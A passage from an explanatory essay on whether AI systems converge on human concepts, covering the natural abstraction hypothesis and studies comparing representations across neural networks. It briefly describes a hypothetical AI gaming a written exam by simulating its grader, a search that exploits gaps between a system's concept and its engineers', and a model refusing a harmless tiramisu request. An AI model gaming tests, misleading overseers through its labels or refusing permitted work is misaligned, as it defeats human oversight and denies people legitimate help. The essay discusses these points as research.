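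In an earlier conversation he had described a game that rewards general ability because the player doesn't learn how to win until late. In the pixel game, this would mean building an agent before showing it a target picture. The agent couldn't rely on "top half" alone. It would do better with rows, columns and edges, which it could combine into any simple target. Two agents built this way might well end up with the same concepts.

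Harwood remained puzzled that people readily agreed that many systems don't share concepts but declined to treat this as evidence against the hypothesis. In his reply, Wentworth named a result that would count against it, but only if researchers can measure general ability without looking at a system's concepts. If a system qualifies as general only once it uses the natural abstractions, no failure to converge could refute his claim. One independent measure would be how well a system handles new tasks in a familiar environment.

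Harwood also suggested ways to rescue the hypothesis. One, from a colleague, Alex Altair, is to measure how different two goals are and show that small differences barely change an agent's concepts. Only a very contrived goal would then produce strange concepts. Another way is to prove that an agent can't pursue its goals better than chance unless it uses a certain set of concepts. Harwood knew of no work that had done either.

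### What the game implies for a restricted system

A restricted system is a narrow agent, so on Wentworth's account it would use a subset of the natural abstractions in its subject. That might be enough, because its readers can supply the general ability. Similarly, people have worked out the meaning of the dances that honeybees use to signal where flowers are. Harwood expects defenders to cite this as a success for the hypothesis, and answers that people learned the bees' concepts only because some people wanted to, and that it took years of study. This objection is fairly mild for a restricted system, because the engineers who pay for an alloy system will want to understand it, although it's unclear how many years they would need.

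Developers also choose the system's senses and its goal. They can give it the measurements that metallurgists use and train it to predict many properties of steel under many conditions. A system trained only to raise one strength score would be more like agent A, with concepts tailored to that score.

One commenter changed the game by putting both agents on the same board. A must now predict which pixels B will flip, so it has a reason to learn "rim" and "middle". The commenter took this as a counterexample to Harwood, since the agents come to share concepts while keeping different goals.

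Suppose an observer sees finished boards, each completed by A or B working alone, and doesn't know which. The 18 pixels on which the targets differ are split evenly between the left and right halves of the board, so the observer can tell from either half who played. Knowing who played also determines the whole board. "Who played" is therefore an exact natural latent over the two halves. The board had no useful natural latents when it was random, and the one it has now is a fact about the agents.

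A restricted system can't take this route, because A learns B's concepts in the shared game by modeling B, and the developers of a restricted system forbid it to model people. Some concepts engineers use exist because of what people want, such as an attractive finish or a comfortable handle. A system with no model of people would have little reason to form these concepts, so its developers would have to state those requirements in physical terms.

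### Sharks, dolphins and backbones

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a position between Harwood's and Wentworth's, and borrows its central idea from biology. Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs, which were extinct reptiles, evolved much the same shape from very different ancestors because they all had to move quickly through water without wasting energy. Jan Kulveit had used the same three animals in an earlier essay that touched on AI. The physics of water explains much of the resemblance, but the resemblance also depends on a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses, which have no backbone, hunt in the same sea and look nothing like sharks.

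On this account, concepts converge in the same way. Learners arrive at similar concepts when they have similar data, pressures and tasks, and when few solutions work. Some pressures apply to everything that computes. Computation always uses resources, so learners benefit from compressing what they know. For example, anyone who knows that 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't need separate facts about apples, sheep and coins. Other pressures depend on how the learner is built or on what it learned earlier, as the shape of a shark depends on its backbone.

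The hypothesis makes graded predictions about whether aliens would share human concepts, and these can be extended to a system that studies steel.

| What the learners share | Concepts they should then share | Does a steel system share it with people? |
|---|---|---|
| The laws of physics | Arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, cause and effect | Yes |
| Size and speed of the things they deal with | Solids, liquids, containers, obstacles, tools | Only if its data come from samples that people could handle |
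| Senses | Whatever those senses can distinguish | Partly, through the instruments metallurgists use |
| Human language and culture | Chairs, money, promises | No, by design |

On this view, a restricted system loses the concepts in the table's last row but keeps most of what a metallurgist needs, as long as its developers choose suitable data.

This view differs from the natural abstraction hypothesis in what it predicts when the learner changes and the world does not. A concept that belongs to the world should survive a new architecture, a new training goal or much stronger optimization, whereas one that learners reach only because they share certain pressures could disappear when one of those pressures is removed. The main example is image classifiers, which usually agree with people about ordinary photographs but can disagree wildly after tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture.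 Designing a classifier to give consistent answers at several resolutions brings it much closer to human judgment. The author concludes that humanlike visual concepts depend partly on architecture, even when the data are the same.

This matters most when a system searches hard for an extreme result. Suppose an alloy system's concept of toughness agrees with the engineers' on every ordinary steel. If the system searches millions of recipes for the one that scores highest on its own concept, it may well find one on which the two concepts disagree. The engineers would then misunderstand the label "tough" on that recipe. They could catch the error by making the alloy and hitting it, but they couldn't rely on the label alone.

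### Replies to the convergent view

Several readers doubted that the two hypotheses are different. One, in the discussion of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, argued that the repeated evolution of wings and the physical laws that make flight possible are aspects of one phenomenon, because wings wouldn't keep evolving if those laws were different. Similarly, if learners keep arriving at a concept, something about the world must make it useful.

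That is true, but it doesn't identify which learners will get the reward. The shark's shape depends on both a backbone and the physics of water, so a designer who leaves out the backbone can't count on the physics to replace it. Another reader replied more usefully that the important pressures are close to universal, because learners need to predict accurately and to use time and memory efficiently. The reader conceded that if learners had to share much more than this, the natural abstraction hypothesis would lose the strength that made it interesting. A restricted system would share both pressures with people. The disagreement is therefore over whether those two are enough, and only experiments on systems that share little else with people can settle it.

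A third reader thought the answer would depend on the subject. An AI system trained on chess would probably share many concepts with other chess players. In the strategy game *Age of Empires*, where players can build a world in many different ways, the order in which a learner learned things would matter more. This view favors restricted systems, since a narrow subject leaves fewer workable solutions. Wentworth's reply to Harwood seems to favor general systems, because it ties convergence to general ability. The two views are compatible if a system performs a wide range of tasks within a narrow subject, such as predicting how one family of alloys will bend, crack, rust and conduct heat.

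One reader also pointed out that concepts are often described as clusters of similar things, and that clusters depend on how one measures similarity. Colors that are close together when described by their amounts of red, green and blue can be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. The reader argued that concepts would be natural only if there were a natural scale of similarity, but that learners could converge on the same concepts if they merely happened to use similar scales.

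Another participant replied that work on natural abstractions uses information, which doesn't depend on distance. To illustrate, the participant drew dots from two overlapping groups, then bent and stretched the picture until no clusters were visible. The shortest description of the dots still involved two groups, and an analyst could still guess fairly well which group a dot had come from. The conditions for a natural latent don't depend on distance either, because relabeling the states of each part doesn't change the information between the parts. But the illustration assumes that the learner prefers short descriptions, so it replaces one assumption about the learner with a milder one, which most learners probably meet.

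### Whether temperature belongs to the gas

A third version of the view comes from a critic trained in theoretical physics, who disputes the other side's best example. Wentworth holds that a few quantities, such as a gas's energy and volume, summarize everything useful for predicting its later motion, and that this is a property of the gas whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence. The critic argued in 2026 that even these quantities depend on choices that the gas doesn't determine.

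The argument begins with entropy, which measures how many arrangements of the molecules fit a given outward description. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements. To get a finite number, physicists divide the possible positions and velocities into small cells and count the cells, a step called coarse-graining. Nothing in classical physics fixes the size of a cell. If physicists use the exact description, entropy never increases. The critic concludes that the growth of entropy comes from a chosen level of description, and that observers with other interests or instruments could choose differently.

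Temperature doesn't depend on cell size. If the cells shrink to a thousandth of their volume, a thousand times as many fit at every energy. Entropy is a logarithm of the count, so this adds the same constant to the entropy at every energy. Temperature depends only on how quickly entropy rises as the gas gains energy, which the constant doesn't change.

The choice of which quantities to keep is more serious, but the natural latent conditions constrain that choice. They select the temperature, provided the observer already knows the volume and the amount of gas, and they rule out quantities such as the velocity of one molecule.

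The remaining factor is the observer's precision. In the conversation mentioned earlier, Wentworth agreed that what counts as a natural abstraction depends on what an observer can detect, but argued that a very wide range of observers would settle on pressure, volume and temperature. Even someone who cared about the position of a single molecule could not predict it much later any better than those three variables allow, because chaos magnifies any error in the first measurement. These errors grow exponentially, so each extra decimal place of precision extends the forecast by only a fixed amount of time. A metallurgist and a machine with better instruments are both far from the precision at which temperature would stop being the best summary.

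Distance and timing also affect what parts have in common. Two neighboring patches of gas share more than a temperature if a sound wave is passing through both. To share concepts, a restricted system and its readers therefore have to model the same parts at the same scale.

The critic also argues that temperature is a useful summary and not a real division in nature, because it has no single physical basis. In a thin gas it corresponds to the average energy of motion of the molecules, but light in a hot oven also has a temperature, and light has no molecules. The natural latent conditions suggest that temperature is a real division. If a gas and the light in the same oven are in equilibrium, their temperature is a natural latent over the two. The molecules and the light share this quantity although they are made of different things, which is a reason to expect very different observers to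 find it.

Two other steps concern how physicists derive the laws of heat. To explain why entropy grew in the past as it does now, they have to assume that the universe began in a very orderly state, and the standard derivation of equilibrium treats molecules as if they didn't interact. These are gaps in the explanation of how a gas reaches equilibrium, but the test for a natural latent starts with a gas already at equilibrium, so the gaps don't affect the result.

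### Theories that may not join up

The critic argues more broadly that physics has separate theories for separate scales, and that these theories don't connect neatly. General relativity has one structure that measures both space and time, while Newton's theory of gravity keeps them apart. Textbooks describe Newton's theory as what remains of general relativity when speeds are low and gravity is weak, but to make that connection exact, mathematicians had to rewrite Newton's theory in geometric terms he never used. Classical mechanics doesn't follow neatly from quantum mechanics either. As quantum effects shrink, the interference patterns become finer, but they don't disappear until someone averages over them.

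If theories don't merge, learners who study different scales might never arrive at the same concepts. The critic suggests that a network trained only on quantum simulations, or only on the distribution of galaxies, might form concepts that have no counterpart in everyday thought.

The translation theorem requires two agents to agree only about the parts of the world they are discussing, which is less than a merger requires. For example, a follower of Newton and a follower of Einstein can each estimate the mass of the Sun from the orbit of the Earth or from the orbit of Jupiter. They would get almost the same figure from either orbit, and both would use it to explain how the two orbits are related. They can discuss the mass of the Sun even if they disagree about whether space and time are separate.

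The theorem doesn't help in this way where the theories disagree. Sunlight passing through the rippled surface of a swimming pool makes a net of bright lines on the bottom. The ray theory predicts that these lines are infinitely bright, which is impossible. The wave theory predicts finite brightness and adds a pattern of fine fringes. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that explaining such patterns takes ideas from both theories. A learner who knew only about rays couldn't get the concept of a fringe by refining the concepts it had.

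The scale of the training data is therefore an important choice for a restricted system. A system that learned only from simulations of electrons might predict the behavior of small clusters of iron atoms extremely well but have no latent for toughness, which is a whole bar's resistance to cracking. Metallurgists would have a much better chance of understanding a system trained on images of grains and tests of whole bars, because they work at those scales.

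The critic's third example is a network trained on protein folding, which might organize its knowledge around energy landscapes and changes of shape that don't match human categories. This example is weaker than the other two because biochemists already use both ideas, so they might understand such a network even if a layperson wouldn't. The critic doesn't dispute that today's networks are converging, but expects specialized networks trained on carefully chosen scientific data to change science more in the near term than general-purpose AI will.

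## The view that capable systems will use concepts people lack

Some researchers expect learners to share fewer concepts as their abilities grow, at least once machines pass human ability, whereas Wentworth expects them to share more. These researchers think a system that predicted the behavior of steel far better than any metallurgist would rely partly on concepts no metallurgist has, and that its output might be correct but impossible for people to understand.

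Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime researcher on the dangers of AI, expects a powerful system's concepts to be so foreign that they would barely translate into human thought. Three researchers at Google DeepMind hold a milder view, that people and machines divide up the world differently and need new words to talk about the differences.

### Alien concepts

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth concluded that the smallest change to his own beliefs that would bring him to Yudkowsky's conclusions was giving up the natural abstraction hypothesis. He quoted item 33 from Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal, which describes an AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Yudkowsky's example was GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. He thought that even someone who could see past the enormous arrays of numbers that make up its workings would probably find nothing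 that translated well into human thinking.

Wentworth then considered what would follow if Yudkowsky were right and human concepts had no faithful translation into a system's own terms, or only one too long for the system to hold. Developers could not give such a system an instruction that kept its meaning in unfamiliar situations. Researchers studying its internals would find, at best, loose correlations that broke down in new conditions. Wentworth thought near-certain disaster would be a reasonable forecast in such a world, and he put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10 to 20 percent.

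Much of that danger arises when a system has to act on human concepts. A restricted system wouldn't need a concept of "human" at all. Its concepts would have to be translated into its readers' concepts, and the readers, rather than the system, might find the translation too long to hold in mind.

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was milder than item 33. He expected some noticeable agreement with human concepts where a system only predicts the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less agreement on concepts that concern actions and what can be done with things, and the least on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is a reflective concept, unlike "apple". A system might sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them and have no general notion of ease, because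 ease isn't in the environment. He allowed that this concept might be general enough to have a counterpart. He also guessed that his disagreement with Wentworth came less from these differences than from his doubt that current training methods can reliably point an AI at any goal its builders choose.

This ranking is fairly encouraging for a restricted system. Even Yudkowsky expects some agreement on tasks like predicting when steel will crack. Agreement is less likely on planning how to make the steel, since a concept like "weldable" depends on the tools that welders have. A system that shared its readers' concept of "easy to understand" could choose the clearest of several correct explanations without modeling anyone, but if Yudkowsky is right, developers shouldn't count on a system sharing it. The system might have every other concept its readers need and still have no way to tell which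 explanation they could follow.

### Why greater ability might widen the gap

One reason is that a better predictor can draw finer distinctions. Suppose metallurgists treat two kinds of steel as one because their bars crack in service at similar rates, 2 percent and 3 percent. A test of 100 bars of each would produce about two failures and three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Records of 100,000 bars of each would show about 2,000 failures and 3,000, which chance could not plausibly explain, so a system with those records would have good reason to treat the steels as two kinds.

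A single distinction like this is easy to communicate. Anyone who knows which of the two kinds a bar belongs to also knows the metallurgists' broader category, and the metallurgists can learn to divide that category in two. But 20 independent two-way distinctions produce more than a million combinations, and a system could use all of them, while a person would struggle with a few dozen.

A better predictor might also find summaries that replace the old ones. A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's essay argued that a system must use different concepts to make much smaller errors than people do, and that these will be either fairly simple but unfamiliar or very complicated. The participant compared people to a four-year-old who thinks that governments do bad things because they contain bad people, and that the solution is to replace them with good people. An adult can follow this reasoning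 and still see that it has little to do with how governments work. A powerful AI might likewise understand human concepts perfectly well without using them for anything that matters.

Agreement among machines would not refute the view that capable systems will use concepts people lack. Very capable machines might all converge on one set of concepts that no person has, just as adults mostly agree with one another about why a four-year-old is wrong.

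The translation theorem can't rule this out, because it applies only when both agents make the same predictions and so doesn't cover cases in which a machine predicts better than people do.

Wentworth illustrated the extreme case with an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Its simulation contains people, but no step in its reasoning uses the concept of a person. It could pass a written exam by simulating the grader and producing whatever marks on paper led to a high score. When another participant asked why it wouldn't simply learn human concepts, Wentworth answered that it would have no reason to, since the simulation always predicts better. He was playing devil's advocate and mostly expects a different outcome.

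No real system could rely on exact quantum simulation, because an exact quantum description of even a gram of iron would take far more memory than any computer could have. Even a very capable machine has to summarize, and the theory of natural latents applies to summaries. Greater ability would therefore give a system finer and better summaries long before it let the system do without them, so the four-year-old is a more realistic comparison than the quantum simulation.

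One participant offered the reassurance that a model trained on large amounts of English, as chatbots are, has a strong incentive to develop a good translation from its internal concepts into English, however strange those concepts are. This would not apply to a restricted system, because its developers would have kept English out of its training data.

### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines have different concepts. Their example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game astonished expert players. The paper suggests that AlphaGo may have recognized a general pattern on the board that people had not thought of and still don't understand.

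Hewitt and his coauthors think researchers should also be cautious about concepts that look familiar. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and his coauthors would rather give such a unit a new name, to remind researchers that what it tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

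They also answer the objection that a long enough description in ordinary words would suffice. They say it might, but that people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find conversation slow and couldn't build words like "houseboat" and "courthouse" from the description.

A harder objection is that the gap has been closing, since larger models now write good poetry, code and email. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap should narrow while machines are catching up with people, but that machines with superhuman abilities will probably widen it again, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what such machines do. But better performance doesn't always come from new concepts. A calculator multiplies faster than anyone without using a concept that schoolchildren lack, and a Go program can find a surprising move by searching further ahead with familiar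 ideas. The 37th move alone doesn't show whether the program used a new concept or just searched further.

The researchers used Gemma, a language model from Google, for their demonstration. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. They added a new word to Gemma's vocabulary and trained only that word's numbers. Each training example paired a request containing the new word with one preferred response and one rejected response. The word therefore came to mean whatever distinguished the preferred responses from the rejected ones.

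One new word helped Gemma write answers of the requested length. When the researchers' test requests asked for 400 to 600 words, or for 600 to 1,000, the original Gemma never complied. Many more answers had the right length when the new word replaced "ensure" in the request. Another word concerned variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would find a randomly chosen target only about 20 percent of the time. Random guessing would find it within 10 guesses 69 percent of the time. With the new word, Gemma's guesses varied much more and its chance of success greatly improved.

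In both cases the researchers taught a human concept to a machine, whereas readers of a restricted system would need to learn concepts from one. Their third word came closer to this. They had Gemma answer each request several times and score its own answers, then trained a word for "good" on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for "extremely good" responses in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good" ones. Asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds, which fits its scoring, since it often scored refusals lowest.

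The difference in scores is modest, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. Its standard for a good answer was also probably not very alien, since Gemma was trained on human text. But training this word didn't require anyone's opinion of the answers, and a similar method could work for a restricted system. The system could pick out the steel samples that score highest and lowest on an unfamiliar latent. Its developers could name the latent, and metallurgists could study the samples until they understood what the name meant. They would lack one advantage of Gemma, whose new word worked in ordinary sentences alongside words like "extremely" and "not".

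A later experiment shows that a familiar word can have an unfamiliar meaning for a model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained a new word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked Gemma for synonyms. One was "lack", which few people would connect with brevity, but it influenced the model's behavior when included in a request. The researchers call such a word a machine-only synonym.

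### Concepts people could learn

Defenders of natural abstraction can accept that machines will have concepts people lack and still deny that those concepts are alien. Infrared was one of Wentworth's examples in the discussion of *Abstractions are not Natural*. William Herschel discovered it in 1800 when a thermometer placed just beyond the red end of a spectrum grew warm, and people have since learned to use the concept even though they still can't see infrared. Similarly, a steel system might have a new concept that metallurgists don't know today but will use routinely in ten years.

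Such examples show that people can learn some concepts they once lacked, but not that they can learn every concept they lack, because the examples include only concepts that people eventually learned.

For a restricted system, it matters a lot whether people merely lack a concept or are unable to learn it, though participants in the debate often treat the two as the same. If metallurgists already have the concept, as they do with grain size, the system's output needs only the right label. If they lack it but could learn it, as with a new ratio of two measurements that predicts cracking, they need a definition, some examples and time. If they can't learn it, just as a tarantula can't learn what Bulgaria is, no label or lesson will help. Yudkowsky's item 33 is about this last kind of concept. Hewitt and colleagues propose new words for concepts people can learn. They borrow the psychologist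 Lev Vygotsky's idea of things a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help, and argue that a new word succeeds only if its concept lies within that range. Chess champions have learned new concepts from a chess program in this way, but they started much closer to those concepts than a beginner would.

A recent AI-produced proof is one test of this view. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-produced mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, told him this one felt like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". After studying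 it for several weeks with other experts and an AI model, Moshkovitz gave a three-hour lecture on it, which Aaronson announced in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026). By then, the proof's main new idea was called "Hadamard with a noise test". The idea builds on a code that researchers had used in earlier attempts.

Another AI-produced result from that week, a faster way to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, soon became much simpler. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) report in *3SUM Made Simpler* that the explanation of the method's key step went from about 18 pages to 7, and that they then found a different solution that takes about 5 pages in all. So mathematicians could follow these ideas even though they were new. But the AI systems that produced them had learned from human text, and the faster method adapts techniques that people published in 1981 and 1982. A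 system that had never read any mathematics might produce ideas that are harder to follow.

It is difficult to show that people cannot understand a concept, because their failure so far may only mean that nobody has found the right explanation. The most likely candidates are latents that combine thousands of measurements and have no shorter description. If a system used such a latent to recommend an alloy, metallurgists could still make and test the alloy, but they would be relying on the tests rather than on an understanding of why the system recommended it.

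## Do separately trained networks converge, and on what?

If the environment fixes the concepts that learners use, networks trained separately by different groups should become more alike as they improve. If shared concepts depend on what the learners have in common, the resemblance should weaken as their data and tasks diverge. Researchers can test these predictions by comparing networks, and have mostly compared their representations of the same inputs.

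Capable networks become more alike in at least one respect. Researchers disagree about how much these networks converge on which inputs they treat as similar, and such convergence is only indirect evidence that they share a concept.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough network infers the reality that produces them.

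Researchers had already seen hints of this. Some had joined the front half of one image network to the back half of another with a simple adapter, and the combined network still worked well. Others had made a component trained on English text work with one trained on French.

The MIT researchers compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on many visual tasks had similar representations, while those of poor models varied widely.

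They also compared vision models with language models. The language models couldn't take images as input, so they used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, giving the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model. For each picture, they listed the 10 other pictures whose representations were closest to its own in the vision model. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared on both lists. Neighbor overlap is the average share of the 10 that match. It is 1 if the lists always agree and about 0.01 if the two networks' representations are unrelated.

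Language models that predicted text better had higher neighbor overlap with the vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16. That is 16 times the chance level, though more than 8 of every 10 neighbors still didn't match. The MIT researchers left open whether the mismatch was noise or real disagreement.

### Why networks might converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes three causes of convergence. The first is that general-purpose networks have to perform many tasks. Many representations of steel would be good enough to predict its strength, but fewer would also be good enough to predict rust and conductivity. The second is that large networks have more capacity, so if one representation is best, they can come close to it, while small networks end up with different approximations. The third is that training tends to find simple solutions, which leaves fewer possibilities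 among the many ways a large network could fit the same data.

The paper also gives a mathematical argument about what the networks converge on. Some networks are trained to predict whether two observations came from nearby moments. In the ideal case, the similarity such a network assigns to two observations is, up to a constant, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than chance would predict. If snow and sleds occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, their similarity is the logarithm of eight, plus that constant. If every event produced exactly one picture and one sentence, both unique to it, then two pictures would occur together as often as the events behind them, and so would two sentences. A network trained on either pictures or sentences would therefore learn the same similarities.

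As a check, the MIT researchers worked out how similar colors are from how often they appear together in photographs, and found roughly the same pattern of similarities in language models.

Pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, and no picture can quite convey "I believe in the freedom of speech." The MIT researchers acknowledged this limit and found that more detailed captions increased the agreement between vision and language models. They also warned that AI researchers may favor designs that behave like people, which would make networks converge for reasons that have little to do with the world.

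Their most important caveat for a restricted system is that the argument covers only systems that do many tasks well. A protein predictor and a self-driving car might have little in common, and each might use shortcuts that work only in its own job. (MIT researchers have since found similar convergence among 59 scientific models of molecules, materials and proteins, according to The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data*.)

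### Five pictures and two networks

Two networks can give every input the same neighbors and still arrange the inputs very differently. For example, suppose each network turns a picture into a single number.

| | Truck | Bus | Wolf | Dog | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 17 | 18 | 20 |

In both networks, the truck and the bus are each other's nearest neighbors, as are the wolf and the dog, and the rose's nearest neighbor is the dog. Neighbor overlap, counting one neighbor per picture, is therefore 1.

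But the distances are very different, which can't be seen from the neighbor overlap alone. In network A, the dog is 3 units from the bus and 16 from the rose. In network B, it is 17 from the bus and 2 from the rose. Network A seems to separate things that move from things that don't, and network B living things from machines.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is a popular similarity score that does respond to distances. Let X be a table with a row for each input and a column for each number in the first network's lists, and let Y be the same for the second network. After subtracting the average of every column,

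CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high when pairs of inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other, and it gives the most weight to the largest differences. It runs from 0 to 1. When each list contains only one number, CKA is just the square of the ordinary correlation, which for networks A and B is 0.43.

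### Networks that look alike by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, EPFL, 2026) identifies two ways large networks can score as similar even if they are unrelated.

Unrelated networks don't score zero on average. Across all 120 ways of shuffling network B's numbers among the five pictures, the average CKA is 0.25. With 1,024 pictures the average would be about 0.001, but real networks produce hundreds or thousands of numbers for each picture, which raises the average again.

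This is the effect of width, the length of a network's lists. Each column of one network has a small accidental correlation with each column of the other, and CKA squares these correlations before adding them, so they can't cancel out. Doubling the width of both networks quadruples the number of accidental correlations, while CKA's denominator grows more slowly. For lists of random numbers, a quick calculation gives a CKA of about 0.5 when there are as many columns as inputs, and about 0.89 when there are eight times as many. Real representations are less random, so their chance level is lower, but it also rises with width.

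The other effect comes from depth. A network processes its input in a series of layers, each with its own representation, and nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond. Researchers therefore usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, while two 80-layer networks give 6,400. Even if every match is a coincidence, the best of 6,400 scores will tend to be higher than the best of 144.

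More capable networks are usually both wider and deeper, so their scores could rise together without any real convergence.

Gröger and colleagues correct for this by calibration. They keep one network's representations as they are and shuffle the other's, so that each picture is paired with a random caption. They compute the score again, repeat this many times, and find the threshold that only 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score below the threshold becomes 0. Otherwise, the calibrated score is

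(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

For example, a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. The correction for depth applies the same shuffle to every layer and repeats the search for the best pair of layers, so the threshold accounts for the chance of finding a high score just by searching many pairs.

They then repeated the MIT comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and calibrated CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for another distance-based score, which measures how well one representation can be rotated onto the other, fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. The chance level of neighbor overlap depends only on the numbers of neighbors and inputs, so width barely affects it.

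A version of CKA limited to nearby inputs showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbors, but not on how far apart those neighbors are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and regard it as a weaker version of the Platonic one, because two networks with the same distances would also have the same neighbors. They found the same pattern between language models and the larger video models they tested.

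A correlation of 0.45 is still consistent with some convergence in the overall arrangement, but much of the original evidence for that convergence came from the size of the networks.

### Relations and distances

The two measures in the EPFL comparison differ in two ways. Neighbor overlap is local, meaning it depends only on nearby inputs, and it ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) investigates which difference mattered.

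They needed a score that was global but ignored distances, so they based it on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest possible total length. A tree over 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees, whatever their lengths.

After calibration, this score also tended to rise with model size across 204 pairs of vision and language models. It ranked the pairs almost exactly as neighbor overlap did (rank correlation 0.968). You and colleagues concluded that networks converge on relations between inputs at both scales.

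That close match may arise because much of the tree is local. The tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half of it. For the five pictures, both networks' trees link truck to bus, bus to wolf, wolf to dog and dog to rose, so the score is 1, even though one network groups the dog with the bus and the other groups it with the rose. Matching trees therefore don't show that two networks sort inputs into the same broad groups.

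Next, You and colleagues gave each shared link less credit the more its length differed between the networks. They put the distances on a common scale, divided the shorter length by the longer, and raised the result to a power. A link that is 10 percent shorter in one network counts for 0.9 with a power of 1, about 0.35 with a power of 10, and almost nothing with a power of 100.

| Power | Share of neighbor score that remains | Share of tree score that remains |
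|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 100 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Any stricter test lowers the scores, so the weaker link between score and ability is the more important result. At both scales, the score rose less with model size as the test placed stricter demands on distances. This evidence suggests that the main difference is between relations and distances, and that the choice of scale matters mostly under the strictest tests.

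The first row also suggests that the distances are roughly similar across networks. On the links that two networks share, the shorter length is typically around 85 percent of the longer. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because distances between long lists of numbers tend to be similar anyway. Still, the distances match roughly, though not exactly, and sharing a concept doesn't require exact agreement. Two metallurgists can both understand hardness even if one thinks in a scale that stretches the hard end and the other doesn't.

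### How near the neighbors are

A more serious problem for the Platonic hypothesis is that shared nearest neighbors are weak evidence of convergence when the collection is small. If a set of 1,024 captioned pictures contains only two cars, each will probably be the other's nearest neighbor in both a vision model and a language model. In a much larger set, the vision model might choose a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption that names the same make.

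Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection from which neighbors are chosen. When it grew from 1,024 picture-caption pairs to 15 million, the neighbor overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between two vision models or two language models fell much less, so a flaw in the score doesn't fully explain the drop.

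The overlap remained stable when the researchers enlarged the neighborhoods in proportion to the collection, always counting the nearest 1 percent. But the nearest 1 percent of 15 million pictures is 150,000 pictures, so the agreement that the MIT researchers found seems to concern broad categories. Koepke and colleagues make the same criticism of the EPFL result, because the 10 nearest of 1,024 inputs are also about 1 percent, and agreement at that scale looks local only because the collection is small.

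They also wrote much longer captions for a standard set of photographs, to test whether the language models had lacked information. Longer captions helped at first, but the gain stopped at 100 to 250 words. Even with the longer captions, vision and language models agreed on the full ranking of which pictures are most alike only 51 to 58 percent as well as two vision models did. Each kind of model had its own consistent fine arrangement of the pictures.

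Whether the trend continues in newer models is also in dispute. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia pictures and found that recent models, ranked by their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests, no longer followed the upward trend seen in older ones. The captions may partly explain this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models on several collections. The correlation between neighbor overlap and general knowledge was 0.46 with the noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful human-written descriptions, and calibration didn't change the 0.66 figure. Cutting the careful descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so accuracy and visual detail seem to matter more than length. Scores on a mathematics test had no clear relation to the overlap.

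Herbst and colleagues also found that vision and language models that had never been trained together reached an overlap just above 0.3 on good captions. This was higher than the overlap for CLIP, which was trained specifically to match pictures with text, but far below the overlap of about 0.5 between two models of the same kind. Their collections also had about a thousand items, so their results don't answer the objection that the agreement is coarse.

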